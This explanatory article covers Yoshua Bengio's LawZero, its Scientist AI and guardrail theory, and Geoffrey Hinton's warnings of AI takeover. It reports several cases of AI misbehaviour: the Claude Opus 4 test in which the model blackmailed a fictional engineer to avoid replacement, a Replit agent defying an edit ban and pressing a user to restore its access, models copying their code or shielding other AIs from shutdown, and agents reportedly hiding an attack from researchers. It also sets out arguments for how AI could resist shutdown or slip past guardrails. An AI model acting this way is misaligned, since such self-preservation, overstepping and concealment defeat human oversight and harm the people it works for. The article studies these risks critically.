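# Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI in 2025

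## Bengio, Hinton and the founding of LawZero

LawZero is a nonprofit research organisation in Montréal that works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it on 3 June 2025 to build an AI that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. That year Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, told interviewers that AI might take control from people or wipe them out. Both men spent decades developing the technology before they began to warn about it.

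Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. His research helped lay the foundations of deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, and he is the most-cited computer scientist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when LawZero opened.

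Hinton, a British-Canadian, began working on neural networks decades before they became mainstream. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, attributes his nickname to that long commitment, and reporters have since extended "godfathers of AI" to Bengio and LeCun. In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible.

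### Neural networks, agents and misalignment

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, arranged in layers that loosely imitate the brain. Nobody writes its rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure shows the network an example, measures how wrong its output is, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Deep learning is the same method with many layers. The finished network may work very well, but its rules are spread across billions of numbers, and its makers cannot simply read them. In an interview with Booth (2025) for TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio compares the process to growing a plant or an animal, where the grower provides the conditions and can steer a little but does not fully control the result.

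Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model produces thousands of responses, each gets a score, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For a chatbot, the score reflects how helpful the answer was. For harder problems, developers use mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check, and they reward the whole series of steps that led to a correct answer. Progress by this method was fast even before LawZero existed. Booth notes that the best model's score on one test of real software problems rose from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% that December.

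Companies also reward series of steps to build AI agents, systems that plan and take actions to reach a goal rather than only answering questions. Bengio's worry starts with this kind of training. The score is a stand-in for what the developers want, and training strengthens whatever raises the score, including tricks. A programming model that fools the checker earns the same reward as one that solves the problem. Researchers call this kind of trick reward hacking. Nolan (2025) describes a milder case in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*: OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT because the chatbot had begun to flatter its users excessively.

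Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. In a chatbot it may be only a nuisance, but an agent with access to email, code and money can act on such an aim. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, so a capable agent might resist correction even if nobody trained it to. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It would not necessarily lead to extinction, which is the outcome Bengio and Hinton fear most.

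### What the two men believed before 2025

Around 2019 Bengio thought little of the danger of losing control of AI. In an interview recorded on 16 April 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalled Bengio telling the New York Times that such worries were delusional, then corrected the word to "ridiculous". Bengio denied saying the first and thought the second had referred to the robots and time travel of the Terminator films, but he did not deny having been dismissive. He had known the arguments for more than a decade, had read some of the literature, including a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and had supervised a student, David Krueger, who kept raising the subject. He told Wiblin that he had set the arguments aside by assuming the danger was so far off that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before it arrived. His underlying motive was that he was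 working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the distant date hard to believe. Bengio says that reason alone would not have moved him, and that love for his children overcame his wish to look away. He then went to people who thought things would turn out fine, hoping one of them could reassure him, but none could.

Bengio's account is candid, but he is giving it several years later and now runs an organisation founded on the view he came to hold. It also explains a belief by its motives, which doesn't show whether the belief is true. Wiblin made this point himself, since critics use the same argument against people who worry about AI when they say those people have read too much science fiction. Others can check only the technical part of Bengio's account, which is that neural networks are hard to control because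 of how they come about and that reinforcement learning makes this worse. He added that he might be wrong and hoped he was.

Hinton changed course more publicly. In April 2023 he resigned from Google, where he had worked for over a decade, and told the New York Times that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. According to Daniel, he admitted that he regretted much of his life's work and consoled himself with the thought that someone else would have done it. Within weeks he was telling reporters that AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change. He argued that people at least know what to do about climate change, which is to stop burning carbon. He feared that AI systems would become more intelligent than people and take over, and that people with bad intentions would misuse them well before that.

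Hinton wanted AI development to continue, with comparable resources going into making it safe. More than 1,100 technology figures had signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI. Hinton called the idea "utterly unrealistic", since China would carry on if the United States stopped.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories. The chief executives of the companies building the most advanced systems also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun did not sign. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, which is probably why people who disagreed about all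 three could sign it.

### The launch

Bengio's own remedy was a research programme. In the launch release (LawZero, 2025), he dates his new scientific direction to 2023, when he recognised how quickly private laboratories were moving towards AI that could match people at most tasks. He stepped down as Mila's scientific director to make time for this work, in March 2025 according to Booth, though other accounts give different dates. Mila incubated LawZero and remained its operating partner.

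LawZero's name comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots obey a set of built-in laws. His "zeroth" law ranks above the others and forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by inaction, to let humanity come to harm. The name is a slightly odd fit because the second half of the law would require a machine to intervene, whereas LawZero's proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to estimate how likely statements are to be true without taking action itself.

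LawZero opened with more than 15 researchers and about US$30 million. The donors were the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt; and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Several of them had funded work on extinction risk for years. The donations freed Bengio from investors who want a return, but much of the money came from people who already shared his view of AI's dangers.

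The sum was also tiny for the field. Booth compares it with the roughly US$200 billion that the big technology companies spent on AI in 2024, more than 6,000 times as much. Bengio told Booth that he would need to raise more, mainly for computing power. He hoped to supply a check that could run on top of the companies' agents and estimate whether a given action was dangerous. He also wanted regulation to ensure that companies adopted safe practices.

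### The evidence Bengio cited

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio wrote that he founded the organisation because of growing evidence of deception, cheating, lying, hacking and self-preservation in the most advanced models. Nolan highlights two of his examples. In one experiment, a model covertly embedded its code in a system to avoid being replaced. In the second example, which was more recent and drew more public attention, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. Anthropic had released that model less than two weeks before LawZero's launch.

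Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests and safeguards. The testers told Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon take it offline and replace it with a newer AI, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the new system's values were different.

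The testers invented the engineer and the affair, and they deliberately left the model no options except to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. According to Anthropic, Claude strongly preferred ethical means when it had them, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

Nobody instructed the model to blackmail anyone. It connected the two facts itself and made the threat in run after run, which is good evidence that its training had not ruled out such conduct. The test is weaker evidence of a settled drive to survive. The scenario resembled a story in which the main character has a deadline and a secret, and a model trained on human writing may simply have continued it in a fairly obvious way. The 84% is a rate within one contrived scenario, not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

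Booth said on launch day that nearly all the misbehaviour on record came from experiments that "almost beg the AI to misbehave". He also gave an example from outside the laboratory. An agent made by Replit, a company that sells AI programming tools, ignored an explicit instruction not to edit a file that could break the company's software. When engineers moved the file out of its reach, the agent tried to talk the user into restoring its access. No one was harmed, but the agent was a product in use, and it tried to get round a deliberate restriction.

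Nolan also cites studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. A model that suspects a test might act out the drama it thinks the testers want, or it might behave better than it otherwise would. Staged tests are therefore poor proof of either danger or safety. Bengio argues that if developers cannot trust good behaviour in tests, they need a different way of training models.

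### Funding and independence

In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant for new benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero did not disclose the amount but said it had now raised more than US$35 million in total, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). Philanthropic funding then seems to have levelled off, because the figure given with Wiblin's interview in April 2026 was still about $35 million. LawZero was hoping for hundreds of millions with government support to carry out Bengio's plans, and a full-scale model to rival those of the leading companies would cost billions.

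In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Later that month, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, announced that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. He said the lab was raising money to grow to more than 200 staff, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*.

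The commitment came on 16 September 2026. The two countries would give up to C$300 million, in the wording of the release from LawZero (2026). That is a ceiling in Canadian dollars, and some coverage lost the "up to". Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, treats the full sum as secured and lists what it is for: an office in Berlin, a larger research team, and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, through a partnership with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. At a rough rate of C$1.40 to the US dollar, the ceiling is worth about US$215 million, some six times what philanthropists had given. (The two currencies cause confusion elsewhere too. The launch figure of "$40 million" in Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* is apparently the original US$30 million in Canadian dollars.)

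This is in tension with LawZero's launch release, which said it had chosen the nonprofit form to be "insulated from market and government pressures". In Booth's article of the same date, Bengio said that he wanted to "bring governments into the governance of LawZero". The two statements are compatible if he meant that oversight shared by several governments would keep any one of them, or any company, from directing the work to serve its own interests. His later remarks to Wiblin support this reading, since he said he wants control over very strong AI spread widely and not left with one or two companies or governments. So far, though, LawZero's main public funders are two governments.

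Nonprofit status frees LawZero from shareholder pressure but does not protect it from a government that pays most of its bills. Solomon welcomed the September funding as a way to strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity" and to have the next generation of AI built "on Canadian terms". That is a reasonable national aim for a minister, but it would conflict with LawZero's own aim if, for example, the researchers concluded that a system was not ready and their funders wanted it in use. The outcome would then depend on whether the money arrives in instalments, who judges progress, and on what grounds either country can withhold the rest.

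LawZero built up its governance in the meantime. In January 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a board led by Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, with members including the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Two former prime ministers, Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and Stefan Löfven of Sweden, hold unpaid seats on a separate advisory council, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*. Taking advice from former leaders may well be safer than giving governments a vote, but it is not quite what Bengio described to TIME.

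In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, the company whose chips train most of the systems that Bengio warns about. The donation gives NVIDIA no ownership and no claim on profits. But LawZero described access to such computing as essential to training Scientist AI at scale, which gives it some reason to keep NVIDIA happy.

Computing costs are a reason to take seriously the comparison with OpenAI that TIME put to Bengio at the launch. OpenAI also began as a nonprofit, in 2015, as a counterweight to companies driven by profit. It opened a for-profit arm in 2019 and became one of the most valuable private companies in the world, and its critics, including former employees, accuse it of drifting from its founding ideals. Bengio replied that "we have the hindsight of maybe what not to do", and that he meant to avoid profit incentives. He has done so,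 since the money that let LawZero expand came from taxpayers, not investors. His answer did not address pressure from governments, the other half of the promise, but that was less pressing in June 2025, when no government had yet committed any money. Two governments now have, and they should soon be able to judge the results, since LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

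## How Scientist AI is meant to work, and the objections to it

Four months before LawZero opened, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the danger of AI agents comes from how companies train them. Developers teach a model to imitate people and then reward it for good results, and either method can give it goals that nobody chose. The paper proposed Scientist AI as an alternative. In July 2026, Bengio and a partly different group published a formal argument that Scientist AI's central component is safe.

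### Where hidden goals come from

A language model first learns to predict how human text continues. Much of that text records people pursuing goals, so a model that continues it well has to reproduce goal-seeking behaviour. Depending on the prompt, the model may imitate a helpful expert or someone who lies to stay out of trouble, and developers cannot anticipate every prompt. In his April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of models disobeying instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down, which he thinks reward does not easily explain. It is hard to see what a model gains by this, but people do protect others like themselves.

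An AI agent can learn the wrong goal even when developers specify the reward correctly. In one experiment, an agent in a video game earned a reward only for collecting a coin, which lay at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which matched the intended goal only while the coin was there.

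A more capable system might take control of its own reward. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a bear that does tricks for fish as a cub but can simply take the fish from its trainer once grown. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and overwriting that number and then resisting shutdown would earn the AI more reward than doing any task. They argue that this is the best strategy for any agent that truly maximises reward. That may be so, but their own coin example suggests that training often produces a cruder agent that pursues whatever happened to accompany the reward. Such an agent is also misaligned, but it is less clear how it would lead to a takeover.

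### Theories and probabilities

In their view, an agent must have intelligence, the ability to act, and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities. Wiblin compares it to a weather model, which forecasts rain but has no preference about whether it rains.

The 2025 design has two parts: a world model that generates theories about what caused the observed data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. A theory's weight depends on how well it predicts the data and how briefly it can be written down. Each extra bit halves the starting weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this to lower the weight of theories with a hidden agenda, since the agenda would take extra bits to describe.

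The inference machine then averages over the theories. If two theories explain the data equally well but only one predicts that a certain drug is poisonous, ordinary training might settle on either, and the system could confidently call the drug safe. Averaging gives an answer that includes the chance that the drug is poisonous.

Bengio and colleagues separate the parts because describing a world can be much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. Programmers can use the rules to generate as many practice games as they like, and Bengio and colleagues want to train the inference machine similarly, on examples generated from the theories. They concede that researchers have tried the necessary methods only in narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading companies'.

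Bengio and his co-authors propose three uses for Scientist AI. In science, it would choose the experiments most likely to settle which theory is right, and people would carry them out. As a guardrail, it would block another AI's proposed action when it judged the risk too high. It would also help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. An untrusted agent would be poorly suited to this research because it might hide a back door in the code it writes.

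Bengio and his co-authors claim that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer. More computing power helps an AI agent find better plans, including plans to deceive its overseers. The inference machine's training, by contrast, has a single perfect solution, the correct probabilities given the data and the starting assumptions, and extra computing power should bring the network closer to it.

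This guarantee holds only in the limit. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where a climber who has not visited every spot may have missed a peak. More computing power also cannot supply evidence that is missing from the data. And a network could be dangerous for a time before it reaches the right answer, which is the problem the 2026 paper addresses.

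### The formal version

The 2025 paper contains no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives equations for one component, the Predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability.

First, software would relabel nearly all the training text as a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date. If the Flat Earth Society states on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the dataset records that the society stated this in 2025, which is true even if the claim itself is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. During training, the Predictor must also assign a probability to the claim itself, because one possible reason for making a claim is that it is true. Users can then ask how likely the claim is to be true, whereas Bengio argues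 that an ordinary chatbot can only tell them what a person might say.

The Predictor is a neural network trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after prior beliefs that favour simple explanations are updated on the whole dataset. It approximates this probability because the exact calculation is far too large for any computer. For harder questions, a companion model called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, rather like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest, meaning that its probabilities are calibrated and not chosen strategically, though it can still be wrong.

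Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of an answer on the world never count as reward. Suppose a Predictor forecasts a share price and the forecast moves the market. If developers released several versions and kept the most accurate, they would favour versions whose forecasts push the price towards the predicted value, and so unintentionally train the Predictor to manipulate the market. Under the 2026 rules, developers may record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run, but they may not use it to choose between versions of the current Predictor.

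At the final stage, a guardrail compares two estimated probabilities of a harm the designers have specified, one if the system releases its answer and one if it abstains. It converts each probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount, the system withholds it. The same test can apply to an agent's proposed action.

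In an invented example with a threshold of 2, the chance of harm is 2% if the system acts and 0.1% if it abstains. The log-odds are about −3.9 and −6.9, respectively. The excess is 3.0, which is above the threshold, so the guardrail blocks the action. The table adds two more invented cases.

| Harm if the system acts | Harm if it abstains | Excess log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 3.0 | Blocked |
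| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.7 | Allowed |
| 75% | 30% | 1.9 | Allowed |

A threshold of 2 blocks anything that multiplies the odds of harm by about 7.4 or more. That is strict when the background risk is tiny but lax when it is high, as the last row shows. Bengio and colleagues restrict the rule to settings where doing nothing is the safe choice and say that other settings need a separate analysis. The 2025 version capped the probability of harm itself and would probably have blocked the last case.

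### What the theorem shows

The theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose answers would add more than an acceptable amount of risk over a whole deployment even with the guardrail in place. It says that this chance is no greater than the product of two numbers:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous networks make up, before training, of any group of networks with about the same error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If dangerous networks are rare and training does not favour them, the product of R and C is small.

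Bengio and colleagues argue that Predictors that cause great harm would be rare, because great harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000.

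They offer that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Such an assumption would be unrealistic, because a neural network's mistakes often share a cause. A Predictor that has learned the wrong criteria for manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 turns. Bengio and colleagues argue that networks with such a flaw are rare too, but they have not established this for any specific danger. Given its assumptions, the proof takes only a few lines. In practice, nobody can compute C or R directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in tests would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it.

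The guarantee is also narrow. It does not cover people misusing an honest Predictor, or the Predictor's own mistakes from too little data or computing power. It also does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal, because the theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior rather than by the facts. The paper sets out requirements for an algorithm to label the text, but does not provide a finished one. This is a serious gap, because a labelling program that recorded opinions as facts would make everything built on it unreliable.

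The paper reports no experiments and leaves empirical testing to future work. Bengio and some of his co-authors have published experiments on existing language models, including one in which models recognised noise that the researchers had added to their internal activity, but these do not test Scientist AI. Developers could run a cheaper trial by retraining an existing language model on relabelled text and checking whether it became more honest. In December 2026, with LawZero's first demonstrations still to come, the case for Scientist AI probably rests on argument.

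### Objections to a system that only predicts

A system without goals could still give its users a dangerous plan. Asked how to cure cancer, it might truthfully reply that the fastest way is to build and use a powerful agent. The 2025 paper discusses a similar problem: a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The paper proposes a guardrail, a second copy of the system that checks whether each answer is safe to release. Bengio and colleagues add that this will not be enough without laws and treaties. The 2026 Predictor only assigns probabilities to statements, so it does not write plans. But a simple program could generate thousands of plans and use the Predictor to select the one most likely to succeed, so most of the protection has to come from the guardrail and the people who control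 it.

Some critics doubt that a system which never acts could do science well. Observation alone often cannot show whether one thing causes another or whether both have a common cause, so scientists usually intervene to find out. The reply is that Scientist AI would learn from experiments that people have already run and would propose new ones. The 2026 design also lets ordinary, auditable software around the Predictor search databases and run simulations. That seems a good answer in principle, but a company whose agents run their own experiments may learn faster than one that waits for people to approve and perform them.

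Forecasts that affect what they predict raise a different difficulty. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system to predict as if it did not exist or had no influence, so that it could not steer an election by forecasting the result. But voters would read the forecast, so it would describe a slightly different world, one in which they had not read it. The 2026 paper instead treats the release of a forecast as an event that has effects, and proposes searching for a forecast that will still be right after people have read it. Sometimes there are several such forecasts, as with a bank that will fail if it is forecast to fail and survive otherwise. The software around the Predictor then chooses by explicit rules, for example by preferring the less harmful outcome. This approach makes the forecasts more accurate, but whoever writes the rules sometimes decides what happens.

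A network may also contain information that never reaches its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). The Explainer helps by putting the reasoning into ordinary language, and training penalises reasoning that does not support its conclusion. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that this is not a full solution, and says that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. That distinction may not matter much for a guardrail, since silence about a hazard can do as much damage as a lie. Bengio replies that serious harm would require many such failures to happen together, but this again depends on the unproven claim that dangerous Predictors are rare.

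### Turning the Predictor into an agent

For a long time, the main practical objection to Scientist AI was that businesses want AI that does things. When Wiblin asked whether the lack of agency was central to the idea, Bengio conceded that his explanation "could have been better". He had put too much stress on predictors that are not agents. He said LawZero's next step after the guardrail was to build an agent from the Predictor.

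For each possible action, the software uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and then it picks an action that scores well. Critics had argued that Scientist AI would be too easy to convert into an agent in just this way, and Bengio now wants to do it deliberately. The 2025 paper had already suggested a converted Scientist AI as a starting point for safer agents, so this is less of a reversal than it sounds. But it does change what LawZero is offering, which at the launch was an AI with no goals of its own.

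Bengio thinks the main danger is training the part that chooses actions separately from the guardrail. If that part were clever enough, it would find the cases that the guardrail gets wrong, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. Part of his solution is for the Predictor to estimate how reliable each of its own answers is, so that the system can reject an action when the estimate is too uncertain. He told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics behind the Predictor's guarantee would extend to agents built on it. The paper that followed in July does not show this, because its guarantee excludes such agents and it leaves them to future work.

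Even a sound design may come too late, because the leading companies are moving fast and have far more money than LawZero. Bengio replies that Scientist AI can reuse most of their methods and data, and that a guardrail for existing agents could be ready well before the full system. But according to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so it would have to keep up with the companies' best models to avoid becoming the weak guardrail that Bengio warns about.

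Wiblin also asked why the companies had not invested in the idea if it was as good as Bengio claimed. Bengio said that they probably did not understand it, since he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them working on small improvements to their current methods. He admitted that he could not promise success, but argued that the research was worth trying because even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable and he sees no better path. This argument justifies the research without showing that it will produce results in time.

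### Is Bengio now an optimist?

Bengio sounded more hopeful by January 2026, and in April he told Wiblin why. Over about eight months, he had turned his intuitions into precise conditions under which an AI would be very unlikely to do harm of its own accord. Because he could now see a way to avoid losing control of AI, he had come to think that a small group using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely. Yet in September 2026 he was again warning about loss of control.

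Bengio's two positions are compatible if he is optimistic that a safe method exists and is warning about what companies are building. In April he was already urging companies not to let untrusted AI systems design their successors, which he thought they were on course to do. His ranking of the dangers is harder to defend, because a safe method makes loss of control less likely only if developers use it. When he gave that ranking, the method was an unpublished theory that he said the leading companies did not understand.

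## Hinton's interviews on extinction risk and the conduct of AI companies

Since leaving Google, Hinton has tried to change minds about AI, mostly by giving interviews, rather than trying to build a safer AI as Bengio is. In April 2025 he told the American broadcaster CBS that people had thought an AI takeover was science fiction, and that he wanted to use his reputation to tell them otherwise, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

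### The interviews

On BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, Hinton said AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within three decades. He also said only government regulation could force the big companies to do more safety research, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations*.

He gave CBS the same range in April 2025, this time for AI taking control from people. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he compares humanity to someone with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He repeated the warnings in June on Steven Bartlett's podcast, The Diary of a CEO. In July he explained his reasoning at more length in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). One Decision is a foreign affairs podcast co-hosted by Richard Dearlove, a former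 head of the British intelligence service MI6.

In August, Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that AI needed "maternal instincts". In September, he spoke to the Financial Times mainly about work, saying he expected AI to bring massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits, making "a few people much richer and most people poorer" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). At the end of the year, he told Jake Tapper of CNN that the chance of AI taking over was still 10% to 20% and called for mandatory safety testing of chatbots, according to sozai.app's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns AI has ‘progres…*, a machine-made summary and transcript.

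On One Decision, Hinton illustrated his forecast about jobs with the example of a niece who answers letters for a health service. A chatbot cut her time per letter from 25 minutes to five, so the service needed a fifth as many people to answer the same number of letters. He added that this would do no harm where people want much more of a service, as with medical care. The number of jobs lost therefore depends on how much demand grows as costs fall, which he did not try to estimate.

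### From subgoals to takeover

Hinton's argument about extinction starts with how neural networks learn. Nobody writes a network's rules by hand, so developers have roughly as much control over it as parents have over a child. He told One Decision that rewards and punishments help but a good example matters most, and that companies train chatbots on everything they can find on the web, "including the diaries of serial killers".

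A system given a goal can work out its own subgoals for reaching it. In Hinton's example, a system told to get from Britain to North America will derive the subgoal of getting to an airport. He expects a capable agent to similarly derive the subgoals of staying switched on and gaining more control.

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts a more alarming example that Hinton gave the Atlantic in September 2026. A moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton thinks more intelligence may make AI safer, but only if the system's main concern is human well-being. A system can understand what people want without pursuing it, and Hinton says that today's systems care mainly about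 achieving whatever goal they have.

Hinton's evidence for subgoals was weak in 2025. He told One Decision about Claude's blackmail threat and stressed that the model "came up with that plan", but did not mention that the testers had left it few options. By September 2026 he had stronger evidence. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had been instructed to find out how to exploit a software flaw, but according to Hinton they also worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they had done from the researchers. Unlike the blackmail test, the attack had a real target, but exploiting software is not an innocent goal like cleaning the air.

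Next comes the gap in intelligence. Hinton told CBS that when one being is much cleverer than another, the cleverer one is nearly always in charge. He thought superintelligence might arrive in 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of it within 10, according to PPC Land. (Nolan, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, takes the 10 years to refer to AI with merely humanlike abilities, which is an easier milestone.)

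One Decision's other host, Kate McCann, asked whether people could just turn AI off at the wall. Hinton called this the obvious sensible question but gave two reasons to doubt that they could. A superintelligent AI could persuade the people in charge of the switch not to use it, and by then it might also be running the data centres and able to interfere with the switch itself. He said much the same to CNN in September 2026, when a Republican senator blocked a bill to give the American government power to shut down dangerous AI, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

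Hinton's comparison between more and less intelligent beings is suggestive, but it draws on animals and people, whose drives come from evolution, whereas developers have at least some influence over what an AI wants. Hinton agrees, and his argument relies on that influence because he sees no chance of building an AI that is smarter than people but unable to wipe them out. In his view, safety therefore depends on the AI not wanting to, and he says nobody knows how to ensure that.

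Hinton argues that competition makes it less likely that anyone will find out how to make AI safe in time. He says companies chasing short-term profits spend too little on safety research and lobby against rules that would make them do more. Outsiders can check these claims about spending and lobbying more easily than the rest of his argument.

Hinton separates the risk of AI acting on its own from misuse by people. He told Fortune that misuse is "already here" in fake videos and cyberattacks, and may soon include viruses. He is worried enough about it to have spread his savings across several banks. He told CBS that he talks more about takeover because people had dismissed it, not because he thinks it is more important. He is more hopeful that governments will cooperate on preventing takeover than on misuse, since none of them wants to lose control to a machine. He cites the Cold War as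 a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent a nuclear war.

### One figure for several events

Hinton's figures barely changed between 2024 and 2026, but the event they described did.

| Date and outlet | Event | Time span | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | Human extinction | Three decades | 10–20% |
| April 2025, CBS | AI takes control | None given | 10–20% |
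| June 2025, The Diary of a CEO | AI wipes people out | None given | 10–20% |
| December 2025, CNN | AI takes over | None given | 10–20% |
| September 2026, BBC | Human extinction | None reported | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| November 2026, Channel 4 News | AI exterminates humanity | None given | "Significant chance" |

People could survive an AI takeover. If both figures were meant precisely and extinction came only through a takeover, at least half of all takeovers would have to end in extinction. (The share is half if the chance of takeover is 20% and of extinction 10%, and it rises to all of them if the two chances are equal.) Hinton doesn't seem to believe anything so definite. He told the Atlantic that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, but would still often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

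Hinton acknowledges that his estimate is rough. He told CBS that the chance of an AI takeover was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that much. He said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Elon Musk on 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess". On The Diary of a CEO he called it a gut feeling, based on the hope that people are ingenious and are still the ones building the systems. In 2024 he had said that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he gave a lower one because other experts thought the danger was smaller. The estimate he gives publicly is therefore partly an average of other people's opinions, so its agreement with theirs is weak evidence that it is right.

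The figure Hinton gave the BBC in September 2026 also came from someone else. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, had just said that the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hinton then told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Because he was responding to Hubinger's estimate rather than making a new forecast, the change from "10–20%" to "10%" is not a sign that he had become less worried.

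Some coverage adds to the confusion by listing such figures together as "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) does this with Hinton's range, but notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. The range is probably best read as Hinton's way of saying that disaster is unlikely but far too likely to ignore, because a real estimate would probably have changed during two years in which he kept saying that AI was progressing faster than he had expected.

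### What he says about the companies

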